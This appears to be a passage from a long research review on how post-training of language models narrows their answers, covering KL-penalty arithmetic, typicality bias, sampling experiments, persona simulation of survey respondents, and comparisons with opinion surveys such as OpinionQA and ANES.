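log(q/(1 − q)) = log(s/(1 − s)) + d/β.

Under the Bradley-Terry formula, d is the logarithm of the raters' odds, so this becomes

trained odds = reference odds × (raters' odds)^(1/β).

If 70 percent of raters prefer the first reply, the odds in its favor are 7 to 3. When the reference model is equally likely to give either reply, a weight of 1 leaves those odds unchanged, so the trained model gives the first reply 70 percent of the time. A weight of 0.5 squares the odds, and a weight of 0.1 raises them to the tenth power.

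| Penalty weight | 70% of raters prefer it, even reference | 51% prefer it, even reference | 70% prefer it, reference gives it 20% | Balanced reply C, even reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | 51% | 37% | 42% |
| 0.5 | 84.5% | 52% | 58% | 50% |
| 0.1 | 99.98% | 60% | 99.9% | 80% |

The last column uses the three replies about the tax. The scores that best fit those comparisons are 0 for C, the balanced reply, −0.14 for A and −0.69 for B. At a weight of 0.1, the trained model gives C 80 percent of the time, although only 20 percent of raters put it first. It almost never gives B, which 35 percent put first. The two steps can therefore turn a divided group of raters into a model that usually gives a balanced answer. With the 60/40 population, they would produce a model that mostly takes the majority's side.

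Xiao and colleagues stress the role of the reference model. Training reproduces the raters' split only if the penalty weight is 1 and the reference model favors neither reply. If the reference model almost never gives a particular reply, the trained model may rarely give it either, even if most raters prefer it. Xiao and colleagues use the term "preference collapse" for the extreme case, where the model practically ignores a minority's preferences. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion for rewards that only mark answers as valid or invalid. As the penalty weight shrinks, any advantage in validity eventually outweighs closeness to the original model.

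Xiao and colleagues tested whether reference models are this uneven by generating pairs of replies with two small models, Llama-2-7B and OPT-1.3B. In most pairs, the reference model gave nearly all the probability to one reply, while the reward model's preferences were more even. They suspect that length is partly responsible, because each extra word lowers a text's probability. But a long reply and a short one can express the same opinion, so a large gap in probability between two replies is only weak evidence that the model strongly favors one opinion.

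Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026), in *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, tested the effect of the penalty weight more directly. They used questions about everyday decisions with two possible answers, one for each end of a cultural scale, such as individualism and collectivism. They trained reward models on labels that always favoured one end, and then used these to train Llama-3.1. On new questions, with the results averaged over both directions of training so that 50 percent means no effect, the model leaned toward the favoured end on these shares of questions:

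| Penalty weight | Questions on which the model chose the favoured end |
|---|---|
| 0.2 | 52% |
| 0.1 | 57% |
| 0.05 | 69% |
| 0.02 | 90% |

At the highest weights, the model mostly stayed on the side it had favoured before training, as the formula predicts. Its free-form answers also shifted, although the reinforcement learning used only multiple-choice questions. The percentages are rough because the trained models gave, on average, less than half of their probability to the two answer letters. Since the labels were unanimous, these runs show that a weaker penalty produces a stronger default, but they don't show how much training would amplify a narrow majority.

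Developers could replace the KL penalty, as Xiao and colleagues do, with a bonus for variety that in theory makes the model match the reward model's preferences exactly. In their tests this reduced the mismatch by about 29 percent for Llama-2-7B and 41 percent for OPT-1.3B. But a model that matches the reward model may still not match the raters. In the example with three replies, a perfect match would give A 37 percent of the time, B 21 percent and C 42 percent, although 45 percent of raters put A first, 35 percent B and 20 percent C. Dierking and colleagues instead propose that developers choose how often each perspective should appear and train the model to stay close to those shares. Developers could base the shares on survey results, but they would have to decide whom to survey.

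### A preference for familiar text

Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, describe another cause of uniform answers, which would operate even if all raters agreed about taxes. Psychologists have found that people tend to prefer text that is familiar and easy to process. Zhang and colleagues argue that raters therefore favour typical text, and they call this "typicality bias". They measure how typical a text is by the probability that a base model gives it, and write the reward as

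reward = true usefulness + α × log(base model's probability of the text) + noise,

where α is the strength of the bias. If the base model is also the reference model, reinforcement learning with a KL penalty then makes the probability of a reply proportional to

(base model's probability)^(1 + α/β) × e^(true usefulness/β).

Among equally useful replies, only the first part matters. If α is zero, the exponent is 1 and the base model's shares don't change. Any positive α raises the exponent above 1, which has the same effect as lowering the temperature. With an exponent of 2, shares of 50, 30 and 20 percent would become about 66, 24 and 11 percent.

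To measure α, Zhang and colleagues used HelpSteer, a dataset in which people rated replies for both correctness and helpfulness. They compared 6,874 pairs of replies to the same prompt with equal correctness ratings, and estimated α at 0.57 with one base model and 0.65 with another. At these values, a reply that was clearly more typical than the other (one standard deviation above) was 17 to 19 percentage points more likely to get the higher helpfulness rating than a reply that was clearly less typical (one standard deviation below). In four more datasets, people preferred the more typical reply 4 to 12 percentage points more often than chance.

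The bias seems real, but these estimates can't go directly into the formula, because Zhang and colleagues fitted α to the average log-probability per token, whereas the formula uses the log-probability of the whole text. If we ignore the difference, an α of 0.57 and a penalty weight of 0.1 give an exponent of 6.7, which would turn the 50-30-20 split into roughly 97-3-0. But for replies of 200 tokens each, the total is 200 times the average, so the matching α is 0.57 divided by 200. The exponent is then about 1.03, and the split hardly changes. The experiment therefore shows that raters lean toward typical text, but not that this lean is strong enough to cause mode collapse.

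A taste for familiar text is also hard to separate from a taste for good text. Two equally correct replies can differ in clarity, and the clearer one may also be easier to predict. Nik Khah and Bahreini (2026) ran into this problem in *Is the Judge Its Twin?* when they tried to produce short stories that were less predictable but just as good. Raising the temperature made the stories less predictable, but some contradicted themselves. The two researchers read eight pairs without knowing which story was which, and judged the more predictable story better in six of them.

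Their main experiment was about models as judges. Developers often use models in place of human raters, and GPT-4 labeled one of the datasets Zhang and colleagues examined. *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (2026) describes earlier work in which model judges gave higher scores to text they could easily predict, regardless of who wrote it. If post-training strengthened this preference, models trained on other models' ratings could become more uniform with each generation.

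Nik Khah and Bahreini followed two families of small open models, OLMo-2 and Zephyr, through their training stages. Post-training made OLMo-2's stories 7 to 9 percent more predictable and Zephyr's 24 to 25 percent more predictable, as measured by a model from the other family. The models also judged which of two stories was better. Training didn't increase any model's preference for the more predictable story by as much as one percentage point, and the data rule out increases of more than about five points even for pairs that differed widely. This is good evidence against a strong feedback loop in these models, but it comes from only ten story prompts and from models with 7 billion parameters. It also doesn't show whether human raters prefer familiar text.

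Typicality bias favours a balanced reply about the wealth tax if most of the base model's training text on the subject lists arguments on both sides, and a one-sided reply if most of it comes from campaigners. The bias can therefore help explain why a model keeps giving similar answers, but it explains moderate answers only on topics where moderate text was already common.

Zhang and colleagues also propose a workaround called Verbalized Sampling, which prompts a model to give several replies at once, each with a probability. In creative writing, it produced 1.6 to 2.1 times as much variety as requesting one reply at a time. When they used it to get names of US states from Claude 4 Sonnet, the model's probabilities were close to how often the states appear in a large collection of training text, whereas direct requests to a model kept producing a few states such as California and Texas.

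Stating probabilities may not be the important part. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) found that Verbalized Sampling did about as well as asking for all the answers, and sometimes worse. When Nik Khah and Bahreini gave Zephyr a related instruction, to write a story it would produce with a probability below 10 percent, the stories were no less predictable than usual. Still, the gains from asking for several replies show that a model can have a narrow default without having lost the other answers. A user who gets a balanced reply about the wealth tax could ask for five different replies and probably see more positions. Any probabilities the model attached to them would at best reflect how common those positions are in its training text.

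## Experiments on models before and after assistant training

In *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, Jang, Kim and Lee (2026) tested whether an assistant can vary its answers on request. They told GPT-4o, an OpenAI assistant from 2024, to answer A 70 percent of the time and B 30 percent of the time, and sent the same prompt 200 times. GPT-4o answered A every time. When they swapped the percentages, it answered B every time, so the instruction changed only which letter it always gave.

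Other requests failed in the same way. When told to answer 1 half the time, 5 half the time and never 2, 3 or 4, GPT-4o always answered 1. When asked for a random whole number from 1 to 100, it gave 42 in 78 percent of calls. When Jang and colleagues ruled out 42, it gave 37 in 52 percent of calls.

Raising the temperature to 2, the highest OpenAI allows, would not have produced a 70/30 split. Under the 70/30 instruction, GPT-4o's odds of answering A were about 2.5 million to 1. A temperature of 2 would lower them to about 1,600 to 1, and reaching 7 to 3 would take a temperature of about 17. Without any instruction about percentages, the odds were about 670 to 1, so asking for a mixture made the answer more one-sided.

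GPT-4o did much better when a single reply had to cover the whole distribution. For five target distributions, Jang and colleagues asked either for a list of 20 answers or for the probability of each answer. Both came within an average total variation distance of 0.03 of the target, compared with 0.52 for answers given one at a time. The lists are stronger evidence than the probabilities, which the prompt had already stated. The error was large again when lists had only one answer and much smaller when they had two, probably because GPT-4o could then take account of what it had already written. Lists from ten separate calls also had nearly the same order, so GPT-4o was composing a representative list each time rather than making 20 random draws.

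Later assistants vary on the same test. GPT-5.4 answered A 77 percent of the time, close to the requested 70 percent, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 answered A in all 200 calls. Developers can also reduce the failure through training. In *Probabilistic Calibration Is a Trainable Capability in Language Models* (2026), fine-tuning on prompts that ask for random draws made 12 models better at producing them, even for types of distribution that were not in the training prompts.

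### The error at each training stage

To test whether assistant training causes the failure, Jang and colleagues compared three small assistants with their base models. The average distance from the requested shares rose from 0.19 in the base model to 0.34 in the assistant for Llama-3.1-8B, from 0.20 to 0.45 for Mistral-7B, and from 0.20 to 0.54 for Qwen2.5-7B.

The comparison is slightly uneven because base models don't reliably follow instructions, so they were given three worked examples first. Jang and colleagues therefore ran another test that used the same prompt throughout and moved a base model's weights step by step toward the assistant's. For Qwen2.5, the error rose from 0.20 at the base model's weights to 0.46 at the assistant's, and to 0.52 when they continued in the same direction for another quarter of the distance.

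They also tested OLMo-2 after each training stage.

| Model | Average distance from the requested shares |
|---|---|
| OLMo-2 base model | 0.236 |
| OLMo-2 after supervised fine-tuning | 0.321 |
| OLMo-2 after preference training | 0.411 |
| OLMo-2 after reinforcement learning | 0.442 |
| Qwen2.5 base model | 0.203 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder (further pretraining, no instructions) | 0.168 |
| Qwen2.5 assistant | 0.540 |

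The preference training uses direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains the model on pairs of better and worse replies without a separate reward model. The last stage rewards answers that a computer can verify, so raters' opinions can't explain the final rise. Each stage builds on the previous one, so we can't tell from the figures what effect any stage would have alone.

Qwen2.5-Coder is a control for the amount of training. It started from the same base model as the Qwen2.5 assistant and went through trillions more tokens of text prediction, yet its error is slightly lower than the base model's. The narrowing of answers therefore comes from training a model to follow instructions rather than from more training in itself, at least in models of this size.

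### Simulating the public and estimating its views

Survey questions can test what a model has learned about people, which the 70/30 test cannot do because its prompt contains the right answer. Jang and colleagues took 100 questions with five-point answers from OpinionQA, a collection of Pew Research Center survey questions for comparing models with the US public. They described 100 people to GPT-4o by race, sex, age, education, income and party, and had it answer each question once as each person. The average distance between the pooled answers and Pew's results was 0.46. When they asked GPT-4o once per question to estimate the share of the public choosing each answer, the average distance was 0.22.

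With personas copied from the people who had actually answered each question, the distance was 0.48, so badly chosen personas are not the reason. GPT-4o's direct estimates were more accurate than the pooled answers even on the 25 questions where those estimates were worst (0.34 against 0.49), so lack of knowledge isn't the reason either.

Jang and colleagues also gave GPT-4o 100 combinations of a persona and a question, 50 times each, and 57 of the combinations produced the same answer every time. In those cases, GPT-4o gave a single opinion for a six-trait description that fits thousands of real people who disagree with one another. The repetition would be realistic if each description stood for only one person. Some of these opinions also depended on how the questions were presented. When Jang and colleagues shuffled the answer options and reworded the questions from call to call, the distance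 fell from 0.46 to 0.36.

In *Emulate or Estimate?*, Grief-Albert, Bo and colleagues (2026) also ran both kinds of test on base models. They used three base models, the three assistants made from them, and 59 Pew questions from 2019 about economic matters. Each model answered for the public as a whole and for six groups: Democrats, Republicans, the very liberal, the very conservative, Protestants and people with high incomes. In the simulation, the models answered each question 100 times in their own words, and another model matched each reply to one of the four survey options. A human annotator agreed with 74 percent of a sample of these matches. The table gives average distances from the survey results.

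| Model | Simulation, base | Simulation, assistant | Direct estimate, base | Direct estimate, assistant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 0.263 | 0.458 | 0.236 | 0.213 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 0.248 | 0.372 | 0.278 | 0.285 |
| OLMo 3 32B | 0.274 | 0.427 | 0.223 | 0.185 |

The base models were better at simulation in every pair and for every group, even though the assistants ran at a temperature of 1.5 to make their answers more varied. The assistants were better at direct estimates, except in the 7B pair, where the two models were about equal. Claude Opus 4.6, which took only the estimation test, had the best score on it, 0.142.

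The base models simulated Americans' answers only modestly well. Giving every option an equal share, which takes no knowledge of Americans, results in a distance of 0.271 from the survey, and the base models came closer than that in only 11 of 21 comparisons. On a measure that penalises an answer less the closer it is to the right one, they did better than equal shares in 20 of 21. They therefore seem to have learned roughly where on the scale people are, without getting the share for each option right. The assistants' simulated answers were further from the survey than equal shares would have been.

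Grief-Albert and colleagues also measured how far apart the six groups were. The differences between groups were about 70 percent of their real size in the base models' simulations and about twice their real size in the assistants'. If the real distance between Democrats' and Republicans' answers to a question were 0.30, a typical base model would put it at about 0.21 and a typical assistant at about 0.60. An assistant simulating these groups makes the members of each group too similar and the groups too different, so its answers exaggerate the country's divisions rather than represent a consensus.

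Gong, Sanders and Schneier (2026), in *Characterizing the ability of LLMs to recapitulate Americans' distributional responses*, compared the two methods on 84 policy questions from the 2022 Cooperative Election Study, a survey of about 60,000 Americans. They divided the public into 20 groups by ideology, race and gender. For each group and question, GPT-4o mini answered 20 times as a member of the group and also estimated the group's percentages once. The direct estimate was closer to the survey in 77.3 percent of the 1,680 cases. The simulated members often gave the same answer all 20 times. On average, the standard deviation of their answers was 0.42 too low, while that of the direct estimates was 0.04 too high.

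The exceptions were mostly questions on which nearly all of a group's real members agreed. A model that gives the same answer every time does well on these questions, while a direct estimate tends to show more disagreement than there is. The direct estimates were also less accurate for conservative groups than for moderates.

GPT-4o mini may have been trained on published results of this survey, which came out in March 2023, because its training data runs to October 2023. Its direct estimates could therefore be more accurate than they would be for a new survey. The failed simulations would also be more striking, because the model would have learned the right percentages and still not reproduced them when simulating respondents one at a time.

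### Agreement among 105 models

Surveys force a model to play a part, so they don't show what it does by default. *The One-Word Census* (Parikh, 2026) asked 105 models, including GPT-6 and Claude Sonnet 5.5, for one-word answers to 96 simple prompts with no persona, such as "Name a tree". Each model answered each prompt eight times. Of the trees named, 95 percent were oaks. The most common answer made up at least 80 percent of responses in 28 of the 96 categories, and 58 percent in the median category. When the prompt was just to pick a word, 46 percent of the answers were "serendipity".

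For 20 of the categories, Parikh had data on the first answers US undergraduates gave around 2004. On average, the top answer made up 69 percent of the models' answers and 36 percent of the students'. The models' answers were more concentrated than the students' in 18 of the 20 categories. Only 31 percent of the students said oak.

Counting one vote per model, the models and the students shared a top answer in only five of the 14 categories with full data on the students. When asked for a country, 66 percent of the students named the United States, but the models named it only twice in 820 answers. The models' choices don't simply follow how often words appear in text either. If the models had picked among the same answers in proportion to how common the words are, the top answer would have made up 12 percent of answers on average, instead of 63 percent.

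Agreement among chatbots is therefore poor evidence of agreement among people. As Parikh notes, someone who consults three assistants draws three samples from nearly the same distribution. But trees are uncontroversial, and nobody trains a model to be even-handed about them, so the census is better evidence about narrow answers than about moderate ones.

Parikh also tested models with published copies from each training stage. For OLMo 3.1 32B, 23 percent of the base model's answers matched the most common answer among the 105 models. This rose to 54 percent after supervised fine-tuning and hardly changed in the later stages (58 and 57 percent). Part of the increase came from the model learning to answer the question at all, so Parikh also looked at the probabilities that base models gave to about six popular answers in each category. The base models ranked the 105 models' most common answer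 first in 56 to 68 percent of categories, compared with 17 percent by chance, and fine-tuning did not raise that share.

"Serendipity" is an exception. The OLMo 3.1 base model never produced it in 199 attempts, but after fine-tuning it was the most common answer, at 14 percent. Parikh found a possible source in the fine-tuning data, where a made-up tool for generating random words returns "serendipity" more often than any other word.

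In *Is Convergence Inevitable?*, Fortier, Chen and West (2026) tested how easily fine-tuning can introduce an answer. They fine-tuned the Llama-3.1-8B base model on about a thousand examples, including a single metaphor for each of five topics. When the metaphor used an image the model already favoured, such as time as a river, that image appeared in 48 to 92 percent of later answers. When the metaphor compared time to a sandwich, the model kept writing about rivers. It picked up the food metaphor only when the training data contained five to seven copies of it.

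*Towards Physical Intuitions for Alignment Dynamics* (Samanta, Holtzman and West, 2026) compares assistant training to the growth of a crystal. A base model's distribution of answers depends heavily on the text before the question. Fine-tuning makes the model settle on one of these distributions regardless of the wording, and preference training then makes the most likely answers in that distribution even more likely. If opinions behave like metaphors and random numbers, a developer could use a few examples to make balanced replies the default wherever the base model already tended to write them.

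*Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, by Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, examines how training data affect variety. It follows OLMo 3 7B along three training routes and measures how much the replies to a prompt differ in meaning. A version fine-tuned on reasoning from two other models lost 62 percent of the base model's variety at that stage and 4 percent in preference training. A version fine-tuned on broader examples lost 38 percent at that stage and another 23 percent in preference training. When the developer skipped both stages and applied reinforcement learning to the base model, 93 percent of the variety remained. That route rewards things like correct code, so the result is weak evidence about how learning from raters' opinions affects variety.

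On PRISM, a set of prompts about values and contested topics, the reasoning version lost 78 percent of its variety. Its replies still contradicted one another fairly often, but Karouzos and colleagues could not tell whether the contradictions reflected different stances or incoherence. The version with broader examples contradicted itself less, which suggests that its stances had also become more uniform.

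### Three explanations

Skobelev, Fithian and Han show in *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* that a model can give too narrow a range of answers simply because it has learned a distribution imperfectly. They measure narrowness by the chance that two answers to the same question match, which is the sum of the squared shares of each answer. If people split evenly between yes and no, two random people match half the time. Suppose a developer fits many models to small samples of these people, and half of the models learn a 70/30 split in favour of yes while the other half learn the reverse. The models' average split is exactly right, but two answers from any one model match with a chance of 0.7² + 0.3² = 0.58, so every model is too narrow.

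In general, the average model's chance of a match exceeds the true one by

variance + squared bias + 2 × (sum of true share × bias).

The variance measures how much the learned shares differ from one fitted model to the next, and the bias is the average learned share minus the true share. The first two terms can't be negative, so they can only make answers narrower. The last term can be negative and outweigh them. If people split 90/10 and every model learns 70/30, the squared bias is 0.08 and the last term is −0.32, so the models' answers match less often than people's do (0.58 compared with 0.82).

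Skobelev and colleagues then fine-tuned four small assistants on people's answers to three large surveys. At first, the typical chance of a match was 1.6 to 2.9 times the human level for three of the four. With more than about 3,000 examples, it was within 10 percent of the human level for all four models on all three surveys. After a little training, one model's chance of a match rose from near the human level to more than twice that level on one survey, then fell again with further training.

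These results are strong evidence that narrow answers are not a permanent feature of assistants, but fitting error is probably not their main cause. OLMo 3 was fine-tuned on more than two million examples and still lost much of its variety, although few of those examples can have been about any one question. Developers also don't usually train assistants to reproduce survey results, so even a perfect fit to the example answers would not give a model the public's spread of views. Skobelev and colleagues accept that the effects of preference training, such as raters' taste for familiar text, would remain no matter how much data there was.

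Grief-Albert and colleagues discuss an explanation for both the poor simulations and the good estimates, based on a theory from researchers at Anthropic. According to this theory, a base model can continue a text as almost any kind of person, and post-training makes it write as one character, a helpful assistant. If told to speak as a Republican, the model would then write what that assistant imagines a Republican would say. If asked what share of Republicans hold a view, it would give its best estimate, as a helpful assistant would.

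Fortier and colleagues found that base models without assistant training produced much more uniform metaphors when the prompt began with "Sure! Happy to help". With that opening, 87 percent of Llama 3.1's metaphors for time used a river. But putting three famous metaphors before the question also made the answers cluster on a few stock images, even with no assistant in the prompt. A prompt may only have to suggest that a conventional answer comes next to make the answers more uniform.

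Grief-Albert and colleagues also raise a simpler possibility, that post-training lowers the entropy of the answers without changing the character behind them. This fits the 70/30 test, which involves no persona. It also fits the finding in *Sampling More, Getting Less* (Banayeeanzade, Yang and colleagues, 2026) that 14 models put too much probability on a few valid continuations and spread the rest over a long tail of valid and invalid ones.

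Lower entropy could also produce the exaggerated differences between groups. Suppose 60 percent of Democrats and 40 percent of Republicans favour a policy. Applying a temperature of one half to each group's shares would change them to 69 and 31 percent, widening the gap from 20 points to 38. The gap can shrink if both groups lean the same way, since shares of 90 and 70 percent would become 99 and 84. The exaggerated differences are therefore weaker evidence for an assistant character than they first appear.

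Simple sharpening, however, only makes the most common answer more common. It can't explain how "serendipity" went from never appearing to first place, or the finding by Fortier and colleagues that Llama 3.1's most common image for some topics changed between the base model and the assistant. A loss of entropy, plus a few habits from the fine-tuning data, seems enough to explain the results for trees and coin flips. For opinions, the experiments so far can't separate these effects from the effect of the assistant character.

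Under any of these explanations, an assistant may know roughly how the public divides over a wealth tax and still give every user the same balanced reply. Someone who wants to know about the division can ask for it directly, for example by requesting the percentage of Americans who would choose each answer, but the estimate can still be far off. In the invented survey on taxing the wealthy, the shares were 35, 10, 10, 15 and 30 percent. An estimate of 13, 10, 32, 15 and 30 percent would be at a distance of 0.22 from them, which is GPT-4o's average on the Pew questions, and it would make the neutral answer look like the most popular.

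## Comparisons of model answers with opinion surveys

If a model's default answer represents public opinion, it should match what people say in surveys. Researchers test this by giving a model multiple-choice questions that a polling organisation has put to thousands of people. They record the probability the model gives each option, or ask each question repeatedly and count the answers, then measure how far the model's distribution of answers is from that of a particular population. Some studies give the model no persona, which tests something close to its default answer, while others, such as the one by Jang and colleagues, use personas to test whether it can simulate a group.

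### OpinionQA

Later studies followed the approach of Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues (2023), who used OpinionQA in *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* OpinionQA, the collection of Pew questions that Jang and colleagues later used, has 1,498 questions from 15 polls, with the answers of the US public and of 60 groups defined by traits such as age, religion and income. Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues tested nine models from OpenAI and AI21 Labs, of which four were base models and five had gone through post-training.

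Total variation distance ignores the order of the options. If everyone answers "a great deal", a model that always answers "a fair amount" and one that always answers "not at all" are both at the maximum distance of 1. Santurkar and colleagues therefore used the Wasserstein distance, which is the least movement, counted in steps along the scale, that turns one distribution into the other. With N options it can't exceed N − 1 steps, so they scored each question as

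1 − distance/(N − 1)

and called the average over all questions the model's representativeness. A perfect match scores 1.

The measure used affects whether a middle answer looks representative. In the invented survey on taxing the wealthy, 35, 10, 10, 15 and 30 percent of people chose answers 1 to 5. Three very simple models would perform as follows.

| Model's answers | Total variation distance (lower is better) | OpinionQA score (higher is better) |
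|---|---|---|
| Always 1, the most common answer | 0.65 | 0.51 |
| Always 3, the median | 0.90 | 0.61 |
| Each answer equally often | 0.25 | 0.91 |

The most common answer does better than the median on one measure and worse on the other. A model that picks answers at random, regardless of the question, does much better than both.

Even the least typical of the 60 groups was closer to the US public than any of the nine real models. Most of the models were about as far from the public as Democrats are from Republicans on climate change. The table compares three OpenAI models with people of different political views. Ada and davinci are base models, and text-davinci-003 was trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback.

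| Group | ada | davinci | text-davinci-003 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very conservative | 0.811 | 0.772 | 0.661 |
| Conservative | 0.810 | 0.773 | 0.683 |
| Moderate | 0.822 | 0.792 | 0.705 |
| Liberal | 0.798 | 0.774 | 0.721 |
| Very liberal | 0.791 | 0.768 | 0.711 |

The base models' answers were closest to the opinions of moderates, people with low incomes, Protestants, and Catholics. OpenAI's post-trained models were closer to liberals and to people with more money and education, but text-davinci-003 was further from every group than the base models were.

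Much of that drop comes from a loss of spread in the model's answers. On most questions, text-davinci-003 gave more than 99 percent of its probability to one option. Santurkar and colleagues compared its answers with each political group's real answers, which they sharpened, as a low temperature would, until the most common answer dominated. On contentious topics, the model's answers resembled the sharpened views of liberals and moderates. For instance, it gave over 99 percent probability to approving of Joe Biden, although many Democrats did not approve of him. Training on human feedback had therefore produced something like the most common answer among part of the public, which is not a middle position on a question like Biden's performance.

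### Answer order and false matches

In *Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models*, Dominguez-Olmedo, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2024) give strong reasons to doubt that base models resemble moderates, a finding that would matter a great deal here if it held up. They put 25 questions from the US Census Bureau's annual American Community Survey to 43 models ranging from GPT-2 to GPT-4. The questions cover facts such as sex, health insurance and employment, and about 3.2 million people answered them in 2019.

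All the models had a marked bias linked to the label "A", and the smaller ones mostly chose it. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues explain their method with a question about whether a person has given birth in the past 12 months. In their example, a model gives A a probability of 0.82 and B 0.11 when A means yes, and gives A 0.80 and B 0.15 when A means no. Rescaling each pair to total 1 and averaging the two orders puts the share of "yes" at about 52 percent, which is implausibly high.

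Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues averaged over the possible orders in this way for every question. The base models then gave each option a nearly equal share, whatever the question and however large the model. Assistants departed more from equal shares, but not consistently in the direction of the census. GPT-4's answers were the closest to real people's, but on 19 of the 25 questions they were still nearer to equal shares than to the census.

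Suppose a model gives each of four options a 25 percent share, and a researcher uses OpinionQA's score to compare it with two hypothetical age groups. The model will appear to represent whichever group has the more evenly spread answers.

| | Strongly favour | Favour | Oppose | Strongly oppose | Score against the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model | 25% | 25% | 25% | 25% | – |
| Under 30 | 30% | 25% | 25% | 20% | 0.95 |
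| 65 and over | 60% | 25% | 10% | 5% | 0.70 |
| 65 and over, if they held the opposite view | 5% | 10% | 25% | 60% | 0.70 |

The older group's score reflects only how far the group is from an even split. The score stays the same when the group's opinions are reversed, so it can't be measuring agreement with them. The researcher would therefore be wrong to conclude that the model represents the opinions of the young but not the old.

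Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found the same relationship in the polls behind OpinionQA and in two international surveys. Among political, income and religious groups, those that base models had seemed to represent best, including moderates, have the most evenly spread answers. People over 65 and widowed people, whom Santurkar and colleagues had identified as poorly represented, have the least evenly spread answers of any age or marital-status group. The base models may therefore seem moderate only because they don't answer systematically. Moderates' answers may be evenly spread partly because, as Broockman argues, many of them hold strong views on different sides.

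Random answers can also look moderate in a simpler way. On a scale from 1 to 5, if each answer is chosen equally often, the mean is exactly 3. A model that always chose the option labelled A would give the same answer every time under any one order of the options, but its mean over all orders would also be 3. A researcher who reported only that mean would mistake a preference for a letter for a centrist opinion.

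This challenge has limits. A model asked whether "this person" has given birth, with no person described, has no information to base an answer on, so equal shares are not an unreasonable reply. Opinion questions are a fairer test, and on those Llama 2 70B Chat and two Llama 3 assistants did not fit the pattern until Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues adjusted for the order of the answer options. Santurkar and colleagues had already repeated their analysis with the options in different orders and report that their results held. The challenge is most convincing for base models. It explains less about an assistant like text-davinci-003, whose answers were too certain.

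### Errors that change with the topic

In *Machine Bias. How Do Generative Language Models Answer Opinion Polls?*, Boelaert, Coavoux and colleagues (2025) describe a pattern they call "machine bias". In their tests, models had a strong bias and too little variance on each topic, but the direction of the bias changed from one topic to the next, apparently at random. They reject the two ideas that have dominated the debate about whom models represent. One is that a model can stand in for the population, or for any group within it, if the prompt is right. The other is that a model has a social bias because its training favoured the views of certain people.

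If a model had absorbed the views of young graduates in big cities, its answers should resemble theirs on taxes, religion and immigration. Under machine bias, its answers might resemble those of young graduates on taxes, retired farmers on immigration and no particular group on religion. A pollster whose sample has too many graduates can give each graduate less weight, but weighting cannot correct machine bias, because the direction of the error on a topic is unknown until someone surveys real people about it.

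OpinionQA offers some support for the idea that a model's bias varies randomly by topic. Santurkar and colleagues found the group that each model matched best overall, then calculated the share of topics on which that group was also the best match. The share ranged from 39 to 62 percent across the nine models. Even text-davinci-003, which was closest to liberals overall, was closest to conservatives on religion. But this is a strict test, because the groups' scores are often nearly tied. With liberals at 0.721 and moderates at 0.705, a few odd answers can change which group comes first on a topic, even if the model has a mild and steady lean. The bias may also not be random, since one that looks random across a handful of topics could follow a rule that nobody has found yet.

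### Right averages from the wrong people

Santurkar and colleagues also tried three kinds of persona prompt for 22 groups on 500 contentious questions. Most models' answers moved a little closer to those of the group they were told to imitate, but the groups that the models had represented badly were still represented less well than the others.

Li and colleagues describe an earlier test on the American National Election Studies (ANES), a long-running academic survey, in which ChatGPT's answers resembled the public's on average but varied too little. Political scientists gave ChatGPT 3.5 the traits of 7,530 real respondents and asked how warmly each would feel toward groups such as liberals, Muslims and the Republican Party, on a scale from 0 to 100. ChatGPT's average rating for every group was within one standard deviation of the respondents' average. That is a loose standard, since people's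 ratings vary widely, but ChatGPT's averages also ranked the groups in mostly the same order as the respondents' did.

The match was much worse when the answers were broken down by respondents' traits. The simulated Democrats liked liberals more and conservatives less than real Democrats do, often by 10 to 20 points. The political scientists also ran regressions, which estimate how ratings change with a trait such as age or education when the other traits stay the same. Forty-eight percent of the coefficients from ChatGPT's answers differed significantly from those for real people, and about a third of these had the opposite sign. Someone using the simulated data might conclude that older people feel warmer toward a group when they actually feel cooler.

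They also ran a shorter version of the prompt in April, June and July 2023. The June answers were much like those in April. By July, after OpenAI had updated the model, the coldest ratings had become clearly warmer and the warmest had dropped slightly. Regression to the mean could explain some of that, since the comparison starts from extreme ratings, but it should have affected the June answers just as much. The simulated Americans had thus become more moderate because of a change to the software, while the survey answers they were supposed to reproduce were still the same ones from 2016 and 2020.

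Li and colleagues used the 2020 ANES to study smaller groups. They combined sex, race, education and religion into 395 personas and asked GPT-4 and three sizes of Llama 3.1 about abortion and unauthorised immigrants. They defined accuracy as the chance that an answer drawn from the model matches the answer of a real group member chosen at random. The table weights each group by its share of the population.

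| | Abortion | Immigration |
|---|---|---|
| Always the group's most common answer | 56% | 59% |
| GPT-4 | 49% | 55% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 47% | 55% |
| Answers in the group's real proportions | 44% | 45% |

A perfect simulation would score only 44 percent on abortion, because two random members of the same group often disagree. GPT-4 scores higher by giving the popular answers more often than people do. Li and colleagues prove that always giving the most common answer earns the maximum score. In this test, a score above the one in the last row is therefore a sign that the model's answers vary less than people's.

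GPT-4 put over 95 percent of its probability on one answer for about 80 percent of the personas on abortion and almost all of them on immigration. Among the real groups, 40 percent were nearly unanimous on abortion and 30 percent on immigration. Even these figures are probably too high, because the survey had only 6,475 respondents, or about 16 per group on average. Some groups must therefore contain only a few people, who can easily agree by chance.

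On immigration, 55 percent of respondents chose to let unauthorised immigrants stay and eventually become citizens if they meet certain requirements, such as paying back taxes. This is a compromise between expelling them and letting them become citizens without penalties, so here a moderate answer did represent most people. But the models left out the other 45 percent. All four were right about 55 percent of the time, which is roughly what they would get by giving every persona the compromise answer.

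The results for abortion were different. About half of respondents said that a woman should always be able to choose, 23 percent would allow abortion only after rape or incest or when the woman's life is in danger, and 14 percent would also allow it for other reasons if the need has been clearly established. When Li and colleagues gave GPT-4 no persona traits, or up to three, its main answer was that the woman should always be able to choose. When they added religion as a fourth trait and combined the personas in their real proportions, the main answer changed to allowing abortion only in cases of rape, incest or danger to the woman's life. The result for Llama 405B was the same.

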